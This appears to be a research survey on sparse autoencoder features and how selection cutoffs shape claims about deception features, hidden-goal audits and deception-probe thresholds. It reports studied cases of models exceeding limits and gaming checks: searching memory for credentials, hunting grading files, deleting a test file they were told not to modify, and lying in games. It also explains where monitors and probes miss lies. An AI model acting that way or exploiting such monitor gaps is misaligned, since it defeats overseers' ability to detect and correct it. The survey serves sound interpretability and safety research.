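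Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use an example about pets to explain what happens as a dictionary grows. Suppose a model represents texts about dogs as pet + dog and texts about cats as pet + cat. The three directions are perpendicular and equally long, and the two kinds of text are equally common.

| Features available | Learned directions | Active on a dog text | Squared length lost |
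|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pet + ½ dog + ½ cat | the broad feature | 25% |
| 2 | pet + dog; pet + cat | the dog feature | 0% |
| 3 | pet; dog; cat | the pet and dog features | 0% |

Only the three-feature dictionary has a feature that is active on all pets, but that dictionary needs two active features per text, so an autoencoder limited to k = 1 couldn't use it. A penalty on the sum of h would also favour the two-feature dictionary, where the sum is 1.41 instead of 2. Separate features become worthwhile when the strengths of "pet" and "dog" vary independently, because a fixed mixture then fits badly.

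The statement "the model has a feature for pets" is therefore true with the first and third dictionaries and false with the second, although the model is the same. Anyone who makes such a statement needs to say which dictionary they used.

Peng and colleagues found the same pattern in an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature was active on 88% to 100% of the examples for each of the prefixes "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the closest equivalent was still active on every "ah" example but on only 24% to 39% of the examples for the other three prefixes, which now had their own features. With 131,072 features, a broad letter-"a" feature appeared again, active on at least 93% of the examples for each prefix. The larger dictionaries also had a higher k, and the drop disappeared when the researchers gave the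 smaller ones the same k. The split may therefore have been caused more by too few active features than by the size of the dictionary.

The similarity cutoff can hide a split. In the pet example, the broad feature and the later dog feature have a cosine similarity of 0.87. At a cutoff of 0.7, an analyst would report that the broad feature had survived, even though the dog feature does not activate on cats. At 0.9, the analyst would report that the broad feature had disappeared.

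This affects how to read Peng and colleagues' main result, which runs against the common view that features keep splitting. They trained dictionaries of increasing size on two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, at a cosine cutoff of 0.7. When they instead matched features by when they were active, requiring a correlation of 0.7, the figures were 60% and 66%. A split feature is less likely to pass this second test. If a broad feature split into four equally common parts, it would correlate at only about 0.5 with each, while the cosine similarity in the pet set-up would still be 0.79. Most features in the small dictionaries therefore do seem to persist. It is still unclear whether the same holds for the residual stream of models that write text.

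### What changes with the random seed

Training starts from random weights set by a seed, and ideally the choice of seed should not matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features. They used an algorithm to pair each feature in one autoencoder with a different feature in the other, maximising the average similarity. They did this twice, comparing encoder weights once and decoder directions once, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

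By this definition, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The similarities between paired features formed a high cluster and a low one, with a natural place for a cutoff between them. Pairing each feature with its nearest neighbour instead, and allowing features to share a partner, hardly changed the share.

Training more autoencoders recovers some of the missing features, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would have had no match. Features evidently vary in how often they recur, from almost never to nearly every time.

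Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, and counted how often each feature from one reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%. That is much higher than 42%, but they used a different model and dictionaries half the size, and required only the decoder directions to match. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable.

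On Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared features fell as they enlarged the dictionary. The 42% and 30% come from different models, so they are not evidence for this trend. A smaller fraction of a larger dictionary can still be more features. For example, 30% of 131,000 is about 39,000, while 42% of 32,768 is about 14,000. This helps reconcile the trend with the persistence that Peng and colleagues observed. Larger dictionaries may keep most of the common features and add many rare ones, which are harder to reproduce. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found that rarer features were less consistent across seeds, with an average similarity between paired features of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent.

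A convincing label is not evidence that a feature will recur in another dictionary. One of the Pythia features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1, but its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic labels could still score highly there, but few features were stable. This contrast with the trained model held across a wide range of similarity cutoffs, not just at 0.7.

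### What survives when single features do not

An unstable feature may be a different description of something that every run finds. Suppose two concepts lie in a plane, and one autoencoder describes the plane with a horizontal and a vertical direction while another uses the two diagonals. Each direction in the first has a similarity of 0.71 to its nearest match in the second. Both features therefore count as recurring at a cutoff of 0.7 but fail at 0.75, even though the two autoencoders describe the same plane. With four dimensions instead of two, the best similarity can fall to 0.5, in which case no feature would pass even the usual cutoff.

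Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features from one run spread over about 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The main dimensions of one run's unstable features also accounted for the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as for its own. Some agreement is inevitable, because a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a typical direction's squared length. Better evidence comes from a classifier that was trained on the directions from one run to tell unstable features from the rest, and that did about equally well on the directions from another.

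Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 100 known features, 20 of which they put in a two-dimensional subspace. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. Placing many features in so few dimensions is therefore enough to make them unstable, although the researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

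For someone auditing a model, the subspace is a poor substitute for the feature, because a label such as "flattery" describes one direction. If the next training run divides the same subspace differently, the label no longer matches any feature. Losing such labels may often matter little, since unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. But these results are averages, and a particular unstable feature could still matter.

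### Stability against reconstruction

The sparse autoencoder designs that reproduce activations most accurately are often less stable. Explained variance measures this accuracy as the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the designs on GPT-2 with the dictionary size fixed.

| Design | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
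|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

In TopK autoencoders, raising k, the number of active features, from 32 to 80 improves reconstruction but more than doubles the share of unstable features. This trade-off is weaker across designs. JumpReLU with 93 active features reconstructs as well as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable features.

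With a stricter similarity cutoff, more features count as unstable, so all the stability figures depend on the cutoff. The order of the designs did not change. ReLU was the most stable, followed by JumpReLU, and TopK and BatchTopK were the least stable, with nearly identical results. The order is therefore safer to cite than the percentages.

Pooling features across training runs can also avoid the trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. The method needs several runs, and the result doesn't show that a single run could avoid the trade-off.

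The ranking of designs depends more on how researchers measure consistency and choose the other settings. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more stable than TopK, but Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia 160M. Instead of applying a similarity cutoff, Song and colleagues averaged the similarities of all paired features, which gave TopK about 0.80. An average can rank dictionaries differently from a cutoff. If half the pairs in one dictionary have a similarity of 1 and half have 0.6, the average is 0.8, but only 50% of pairs pass a cutoff of 0.7. If every pair in another dictionary has a similarity of 0.75, the average is lower, but all the pairs pass. Song and colleagues also picked the settings that gave each design its highest consistency, so either the measure or the settings could explain the conflict.

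Their results give some support for a cutoff around 0.7. They had a language model rate the similarity of paired features' labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. The top group is too broad to show whether 0.7 is better than 0.6 or 0.8.

### How many features should be active?

If a model combines a fixed number of features at a time, there should be a right value of k. Song and colleagues tested this on artificial data, building each data point from 8 of 40 known directions. They trained TopK autoencoders with 40 features and values of k from 2 to 16, and measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. The match was best at k = 8, the true number of active features. It worsened steeply below 8, where the autoencoder has to merge or ignore some true features, and gradually above 8, where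 it can learn near-duplicates.

The data in this experiment also had eight dimensions, and any eight independent directions can exactly reconstruct every point in an eight-dimensional space. So the peak could reflect the number of dimensions as well as the number of active features. The letter-"a" features are separate evidence that too small a k distorts what an autoencoder learns.

Nobody knows the true number for a real language model. Song and colleagues suggest training several autoencoders at each k and choosing the value at which they agree most. In the GPT-2 comparison, this rule would select k = 32, the smallest value tested and the one with the worst reconstruction among the TopK autoencoders. However, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) found that features respond more reliably to similar texts when the autoencoder has more active features,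 which favours a larger k. The best k therefore depends on whether a researcher cares more about features that recur across training runs or features that respond consistently to similar texts.

### Counting features after training

Even with a finished dictionary, the number of features of a given kind depends on the rule for recognising them. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted features in GPT-2 small that respond to a single word. For a feature to qualify, its strongest activation had to exceed the second strongest by at least 30% of the strongest, at least 60% of the tokens that activated it most had to be forms of the same word, and that word had to be complete.

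With these criteria fixed, they varied how many top tokens they inspected. The number of passing features fell by a quarter, from 219 with five tokens to 171 with seven and 164 with ten. A feature can pass on its first few tokens and fail when weaker activations bring in other words. Rounding may also contribute, because a 60% threshold requires three tokens out of five but five out of seven (71%). The published count of 364 uses 20 tokens, but it comes from a different export of the data, so it doesn't show that the count rises again.

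Changing the criteria had a much larger effect. The number of single-word features fell from 7,171 under the loosest combination in the main comparison to 148 under the strictest. Most of the drop came from requiring complete words, which alone reduced the count from 4,227 to 364. The conclusion that single-word features point in more similar directions than other features held throughout, but the similarity ratio rose from 2.1 to 5.2 as the criteria became stricter.

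Tian and colleagues used a filter that had less influence on their main conclusion. They measured a feature's sensitivity, which they define as the probability that it activates on texts like those that activated it before. They first shortened each feature's example texts and excluded any feature that activated on fewer than 90% of them. For each remaining feature, a language model read 15 examples and wrote ten similar texts, and the researchers counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

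This cutoff raised average sensitivity from 0.830 to 0.983 across 112 smaller autoencoders. In larger ones trained on Gemma 2 2B, it excluded 51% of the features in dictionaries of 65,000 and 79% in dictionaries of a million. Among the features that remained, sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in the smaller dictionaries and 0.85 to 0.87 in the largest. Sensitivity declined with dictionary size at every filter cutoff tested. The filter probably did not cause this decline, since it removed the most features from the largest dictionaries and should have left them with an unusually reliable selection.

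Individual features can be much less reliable than these averages. Of the features that passed the filter in one dictionary of a million, 1,347 had labels that predicted their activity very well, but 82 of these activated on at most half of the new texts. Poor imitations don't explain the failures, because human judges rated 79% of the texts that didn't activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for the real examples themselves. A feature labelled "harmful requests" could therefore stay off during a harmful request, whatever the activation cutoff.

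## How far do claims about deception and goal features depend on selection cutoffs?

A claim that a language model has a "deception feature" usually comes from a search through thousands or millions of dictionary features. Researchers score the features, keep a shortlist, read the labels and test a few by changing their activations. Each step removes features from further examination. A good final test can confirm a feature on an arbitrary shortlist, but it can't show that the shortlist included every relevant feature.

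### The usual search

Researchers run the model on deceptive and honest examples and give each feature j a score, most simply

d_j = (mean activation of j on deceptive examples) − (mean activation of j on honest examples)

They keep the k highest-scoring features, drop those with irrelevant labels, and test the rest by ablation or steering. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes:

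x′ = x + s · v_j

Here x is the activation, v_j is the feature's direction and s is the steering strength. A negative s pushes the model away from the feature. If the model's behaviour changes enough, the researchers report a deception feature.

| Step | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Sort examples into deceptive and honest | The grade at which a response counts as deceptive |
| Rank the features | The size of the shortlist, k |
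| Read the labels | Which labels count as relevant |
| Steer or ablate | The strength, or the number of features removed |
| Judge the result | How many responses have to change |

The scoring formula also affects which features reach the shortlist. In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) divides a feature's highest activation on deceptive statements by its average activation on truthful ones. Suppose a feature activates at 10 on 1% of tokens and at 0 on the rest, in both sets of statements. It scores 10/0.1 = 100, although it doesn't distinguish the two sets. A feature that always activates at 2 on deceptive statements and at 1 on truthful ones separates them perfectly but scores only 2. A top-k rule applied to this score would select rare features like the first before the informative one.

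Setting k, the number of features kept, very low can by itself produce the conclusion that few features are involved. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picks the two features at each layer whose activations differ most between truthful and deceptive inputs, and concludes that a small set of "deception-associated features" switches on or off with the instruction. The reported separation between the two kinds of input is clear, but a rule that keeps two features per layer will return a small set however many features differ. The features might also respond to the instruction to lie rather than to the lying itself.

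Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested how the number of top-ranked features used (k) affects steering on sentiment, toxicity and conflicting knowledge, but not deception. They varied k from 100 to 1,500 under four scoring rules. Success rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell as weaker features diluted or opposed the stronger ones. In another test, they kept the top 50 features and drew 50 more at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 sets they drew this way steered better than the ordinary top 100. A few would do so by luck even if the two groups were equally good, so the safest reading is that a feature's exact rank near the cutoff is a poor guide to its effect.

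Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to feature splitting. When a concept is split across several features, some can score highly and others poorly, even if they steer the model about equally well. Adding close neighbours of the top features raised success in most of their comparisons, usually by one to four percentage points.

### A worked case: keeping a secret word

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 100 prompts that contained a secret word and an instruction to keep it hidden. They counted a response as deceptive if the model withheld the word when a user asked for it. By this definition, an assistant that protects a password as instructed is deceiving the user, so the features they found may represent secrecy more than dishonesty.

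The researchers built attribution graphs and started from words such as "private" and "hidden". They followed the edges towards the output and noted features with labels about negation, concealment or secrecy. They then steered the model with each candidate at a strength of 5, and recorded the candidate as a deception feature if the model's output flipped. This produced 112 features.

A rule that accepts a feature after one flip becomes more lenient with every prompt tried. If steering an irrelevant feature this hard flips 2% of outputs by disrupting the model, testing it on 50 prompts will produce at least one flip 64% of the time. So the count of 112 is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts each candidate was tested on and how many candidates failed.

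Lim and colleagues next compared the ten features that occurred in the most prompts with 100 groups of ten drawn at random from the other 102 features. Steering the top ten downwards made the model reveal the word in every prompt where it had previously withheld it. Steering them upwards made it withhold the word in 21% of the prompts where it had previously revealed it. Both effects were significantly larger than those of the random groups.

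This comparison favours frequently active features because Lim and colleagues steer by changing a feature's activation from x to x + 5x or x − 5x. If the feature is inactive on a prompt, x is zero and steering does nothing. The top ten were each active in 55% to 95% of prompts, and the control features were active as often or less often. The control groups therefore had fewer features to steer on a typical prompt. A fairer comparison would match the groups for frequency or add a fixed amount regardless of x. Drawing some controls from outside the 112 would also help, since all the controls had already flipped an output at least once.

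Upward steering also made the model reveal the word in half of the prompts where it had previously withheld it, which is hard to explain if these features simply promote deception. Multiplying the activations by six may have disrupted the model's handling of the instruction. A weaker intervention might not have this effect, but Lim and colleagues used only one strength, which they attribute to lack of time.

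Lim and colleagues also used a cutoff to draw the circuit, keeping a connection between two features only if it appeared in at least 30% of prompts. They counted the features with the most outgoing connections as the core. Two stood out, labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". Steering just these two downwards flipped every withheld answer, while the 28 possible pairs of the other eight features flipped 45.8% on average. They report p < 0.001 for this difference. But a p-value based on counting how many of the 28 control pairs do as well as the chosen pair can't be lower than about 0.03, so their figure must rest on a further assumption.

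The results make it plausible that features related to secrecy influence whether this model reveals a word, but they are much weaker evidence for the count of 112 or for the special role of the top ten and the core pair. Lim and colleagues did not vary the steering strength, the model or the transcoders, and they reported the circuit at a single edge cutoff. They also used the same 100 prompts to rank the features by frequency and to measure their effects.

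### From two million features to ten

OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment used a longer series of cutoffs but followed it with stronger tests. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features.

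They ran both versions on 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. A response counted as misaligned if a grading model gave it 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of responses incoherent. This process produced a final set of ten features.

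The feature with the largest effect, called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. These tests support the claim that the feature influences misalignment, even without a justification for the cutoff of 1,000.

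Wang and colleagues also repeated the ranking with different data, which gives a partial test of the shortlist. Instead of the 44 questions, they used examples from the fine-tuning datasets. The published ranks make it possible to count how many of the ten features would have survived a shortlist of a given size:

| Shortlist size | Ranked on the 44 questions | Ranked on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
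| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 500 | 9 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 |

The same four features (the toxic persona and three related to sarcasm) make a shortlist of 100 under both rankings. These four also steered misalignment most strongly. A shortlist of 50 based on the fine-tuning data would have excluded the toxic persona, which ranks 58th on that data instead of 10th. The conclusion about the four leading features is therefore fairly robust to the choice of data if the shortlist is long enough, but the other six features are more sensitive to that choice.

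The table omits any strong features that both rankings missed. Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 of 2.1 million features, or about 0.05%. Saying that the toxic persona "most strongly controls" misalignment implies that no other feature controls it more, but they didn't test most of the others. The first round of steering could also have removed good candidates. A feature that needs a strength of 0.6, or one that works at 0.2 but makes the model incoherent at 0.4, might not have reached the final 40.

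The toxic persona feature could also give auditors early warning of misalignment. It was noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score first rose above zero at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Part of this lead may come from the cutoffs, because the feature's activation can rise slightly, but a response that moves from grade 1 to grade 3 still counts as zero misalignment. Comparing the activation with the average grade would show how much earlier the feature responds.

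### When more steering reverses the effect

Testing a feature at a single steering strength can give the wrong idea of what it does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. When the researchers steered away from this feature, the model stopped searching and pursued the task by ordinary means. When they steered moderately towards it, the model also searched less, but because it refused to continue more often.

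In other settings, moderate steering towards such features increased the misaligned action, and stronger steering suppressed it. The researchers suggest that these features represent both the act and its wrongness, so weak steering makes the act more salient and strong steering triggers refusal. Someone who tested only one strength could conclude either that the feature causes the behaviour or that it guards against it, depending on the strength they chose. Testing many strengths avoids this mistake, although the published curve covers only one feature on one transcript.

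Another cutoff is how much incoherent output a steering experiment tolerates. To test whether Claude Mythos Preview behaves well only because it recognises tests, Anthropic steered an early version away from three directions related to being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. It used a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest that kept garbled or unusual outputs negligible. This steering moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Steering with random directions had smaller or insignificant effects on misaligned behaviour.

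The increase in misuse is evidence that the model's representation of being tested affects its behaviour. The limited effect on deception is harder to interpret, because a strength of 0.1 may have only partly suppressed that representation. Raising the strength wouldn't settle the question, since a model producing garbled output may deceive less competently. Measuring how much of the representation remains at each strength would be more informative. The strength of 0.1 can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.4, because Anthropic steered at every layer and OpenAI at only one.

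### When a search finds nothing

Failing to find a feature for a hidden goal is weaker evidence that none exists when the search's cutoffs are likely to discard one. Suppose a model has such a feature, with an 80% chance of surviving each of four cutoffs. The search will find it 41% of the time. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the feature exists, an empty search should lower that estimate only to about 6%. If the feature had a 95% chance of surviving each cutoff, the estimate should fall to 2%. Confirmed findings are different, because once researchers have tested a feature directly, it no longer matters how likely they were to miss it.

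Kapelko's claim that deception is "distributed" is negative in this sense, since it means that removing a small set of features cannot eliminate deception. The experiment used DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, and 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 truthful statements. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, trained the model on the deceptive statements for five epochs, and measured deception again. Kapelko limited the number of features removed so that perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, would not rise by more than a preset amount. The paper does not give that amount.

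The deception score fell after each removal and recovered during retraining. But relearning deception from deceptive examples doesn't show that it was originally distributed across features. It could have been confined to the removed features, and the model could have learned a replacement. The perplexity limit may also have stopped the removal while important features remained. Because the deception score is calculated from feature activations, its recovery doesn't directly show that the model gave more false answers.

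Perplexity rose from about 41.5 to 56.5 over the ten cycles, which Kapelko takes as a sign that the deception features also serve other purposes. But most of the rise came during retraining, and repeated training on a narrow set of statements could cause it without any ablation. It would help to compare these results with retraining without removing anything, and with removing an equal number of random features, which Kapelko also recommends. Until someone runs these comparisons at several perplexity limits, the experiment can't distinguish distributed deception from a model that relearns easily.

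### Silent labels

Another negative claim is that most features with deception-related labels stay inactive when a model lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a political game in which a player with a secret role can win by lying about it. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. For Gemma 2, they searched the labels in an existing feature dictionary for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty" and checked whether the matching features were active during the lies. Most were not, including one labelled "deception and betrayal". Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

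These results depend on the activation level at which a feature counts as active, which DeLeeuw and colleagues do not state, and on a search limited to features whose labels contain relevant words. They show that an auditor shouldn't rely on these particular labels to detect lies, but not that the dictionary contains no information about lying.

Features that each seem uninformative about deception can together form a useful detector. Suppose that 100 independent features are each 0.2 standard deviations more active, on average, on lies than on honest responses. If an auditor monitors one of them and allows 1% false positives, it will flag 1.7% of lies. The sum of all 100 separates lies from honest responses by two standard deviations and flags 37% of lies at the same false positive rate.

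*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a detector of this kind. The detector also selects features by searching labels for words such as "lie" and "deceit", but it keeps all 1,598 matches and trains a classifier on their highest, lowest and average activations over a response. The classifier caught most lies even when it flagged only 0.1% of honest responses, but catching more than 99% of lies required a false positive rate above 10%. This rules out a general claim that features with deception labels contain no useful signal. It doesn't contradict the results from the game, because the lies came from a different dataset. Comparing the classifier with one built from 1,598 random features would show whether the labels contributed anything.

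*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares probes on Gemma-2-27B's ordinary activations with probes on its sparse autoencoder features, without relying on feature labels. The two kinds of probe performed about equally well on most datasets, though the feature probes were slightly worse on average. So at the one layer tested, the autoencoder preserved most of the information a probe can use, though it may not have put that information into a single feature labeled "deception".

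DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by steering Llama 3.3 70B with over 100 hand-selected features. Turning features with deception labels fully down or up did not prevent the model from lying about its role. Turning down a banana feature did stop it from mentioning bananas. This makes the negative result more convincing, because it shows that the steering worked for at least some concepts.

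However, suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, though it made the text much less coherent. Turning up a feature for linking words in formal declarations led to guilty admissions, and turning up one for people falling for tricks made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise wouldn't. Whether the first result counts as preventing deception depends on how strict the rule on coherence is. A search for deception labels would have missed the feature for linking words. These exceptions support the narrower conclusion that suppressing one feature with a deception label usually wasn't enough to prevent the lie, and DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

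In a second experiment, some features separated responses in which Llama carried out an insider trade from those in which it refused. The most distinctive features concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and trade-execution code. These describe the subject of a response that carries out a trade, so the separation may reflect the difference between trading and refusing, and is weak evidence about whether the features track deception.

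None of these deception studies reran its whole search with other shortlist sizes and steering strengths and reported whether its main claim still held. The effect of these cutoffs on claims about deception features is therefore mostly unknown.

### Audits with a planted goal

A failed search is easier to interpret when researchers know there was something to find. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective involving reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model. They then asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three of the four teams identified it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is good evidence that an audit can find a planted goal, but one model and four teams are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that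 such an exercise can't be repeated once participants know the answer, so the same teams couldn't try again with a different cutoff.

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One of the agent's tools lists sparse autoencoder features. It records the 50 most active features at every token of 50 prompts, removes those related to grammar and formatting, and has a language model score how well the remaining features at each token fit a common theme. The tool then drops tokens that score below 0.4. An audit succeeds if any of the agent's ten final guesses matches the hidden behaviour.

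The 0.4 cutoff has more support than most in this area. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 11 values from 0 to 1 on 12 development models and chose the one that most often left useful evidence. Lower values admitted too much noise and higher ones removed too many positions. But they judged each value by the evidence it produced on one fixed prompt, not by whether the agent solved the audit, and they did not report a similar sweep for the top-50 feature cutoff.

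At these settings, the feature tool provided little benefit on any type of model. The main exception was a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered the scepticism in one of 16 runs without the tool and in eight of 16 with it, after seeing features related to AI governance and criticism of government. That model was one of the 12 used to choose the 0.4 cutoff, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on a new model. Other tools did better on it, with 14 or 15 successes.

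The overall result was poor even though some features contained relevant evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the tool listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A better coherence cutoff wouldn't have helped, because the relevant features had already passed it. An audit can therefore fail before or after the last cutoff, and a report that "the audit found no hidden goal" is consistent with either failure.

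### What the 2026 system cards state

In February 2026, Anthropic reported using sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs as "practical tools" in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview card, published in April, gives more detail, including the 99th-percentile rule for selecting transcripts and the steering strength of 0.1. It says an automated process selected features by comparing contrasting examples of concepts such as deception and reward hacking, but it does not state how many features the process kept for each concept or how high their scores had to be.

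The missing details matter less for the positive findings. In one transcript that the 99th-percentile rule flagged, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched for files that would reveal how its work would be graded. The feature helped the researchers find the episode, but the evidence for what happened is the transcript text, which shows the search and the grading files. Whether the model represented its action as manipulation is less certain, because that inference relies on the feature's label.

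The card interprets inactive features in two different ways. For the overly broad database search, Anthropic took the inactivity as a sign of an accident. In another episode, the model deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify, and no feature for awareness of a grader was active. But the model was thinking about how a grader would react, according to a separate method that trains a model to describe activations in words. The researchers attributed this feature inactivity to the autoencoder, which they thought might be too small to have learned such a feature.

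Both interpretations could be correct. The first fitted the other evidence that the query was a mistake, and the second had support from another method. But the autoencoder could equally lack a feature for the kind of intent behind a deliberate database search. To use a lack of activation as evidence, researchers would need examples of deliberate searches in which the relevant features did activate, and a count of how often they failed to.

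The card's figures for evaluation awareness, the recognition that a conversation is a test, also depend on how the results are grouped. Using the model's own text and a method that describes its activations in words, the researchers found awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns during simulated audits. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and counting those as aware would raise the figure to 17.0%. Grouped by conversation instead of by turn, 28.7% of conversations contain at least one turn of unspoken awareness, as do a majority of full investigations.

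The contrast with ordinary use is much less sensitive to these choices. The researchers found unspoken awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions, or roughly 0.3%. Even the lowest figure for the audits is about 25 times as high, so the claim that the model recognised audits more often than it mistook ordinary work for a test doesn't depend on how they classify the ambiguous turns. However, the coding sessions involved lower stakes, which may account for some of the difference.

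## How does the threshold of a deception probe set its reported success?

A deception probe's published success rate applies to one detection threshold, and that threshold depends on the honest responses researchers used to set it.

### From token scores to a flag

Much of the recent work builds on the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Researchers tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then insert the same statement of fact as its reply in both cases (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026). The probe is a classifier trained to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the classifier sees "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. This pushes it to learn the effect of the instruction instead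 of the truth of the statement.

At each token t of a new response, the probe computes a score

s_t = w · x_t + b

where x_t is the activation at that token, and w and b are numbers learned in training. The score of the whole response, S, is the average of s_t over its tokens. The threshold τ for a 1% false positive rate comes from honest responses to everyday instructions, usually from a collection called Alpaca:

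τ = the 99th percentile of S over the calibration responses

With 1,000 calibration responses, only ten score above τ, so the position of τ depends on a few unusual responses. Even if the probe is later run on the same kind of text, its true false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%.

Averaging over tokens can hide a short lie in a long response. If 20 tokens score 3 and the other 380 score 0, the average is 0.15. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried taking the highest token score instead. With the threshold set to flag 1% of Alpaca responses, one of their detectors then caught 55% of lies instead of 41%. But their figures imply that the share of honest test answers it flagged also rose, from about 2.5% to about 5%.

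### Which measures show the threshold?

The most common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on the threshold because it uses only the ranking.

Balanced accuracy does use a threshold, but combines the two kinds of error:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

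A probe with 73% recall and a 1% false positive rate has the same balanced accuracy (0.86) as a probe with 92% recall and a 20% false positive rate. On a million honest responses, the first would raise 10,000 false alarms and the second 200,000.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the most informative of the three because it shows what share of lies the probe catches at a given rate of flagging honest responses. It can still mislead if researchers fix the rate on one set of honest responses and measure recall in a different setting.

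A probe with a high AUROC can still have zero recall at a given threshold. Al Zami and colleagues tested a probe of the kind described above on Llama-3.3-70B, using questions about hazardous subjects to which the model falsely denied knowing the answer. The probe usually scored lies higher than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.936. But it flagged none of the 139 lies at the Alpaca threshold, because they all scored below the most suspicious 1% of everyday responses. Its balanced accuracy was 0.500, so it flagged practically none of the honest answers either.

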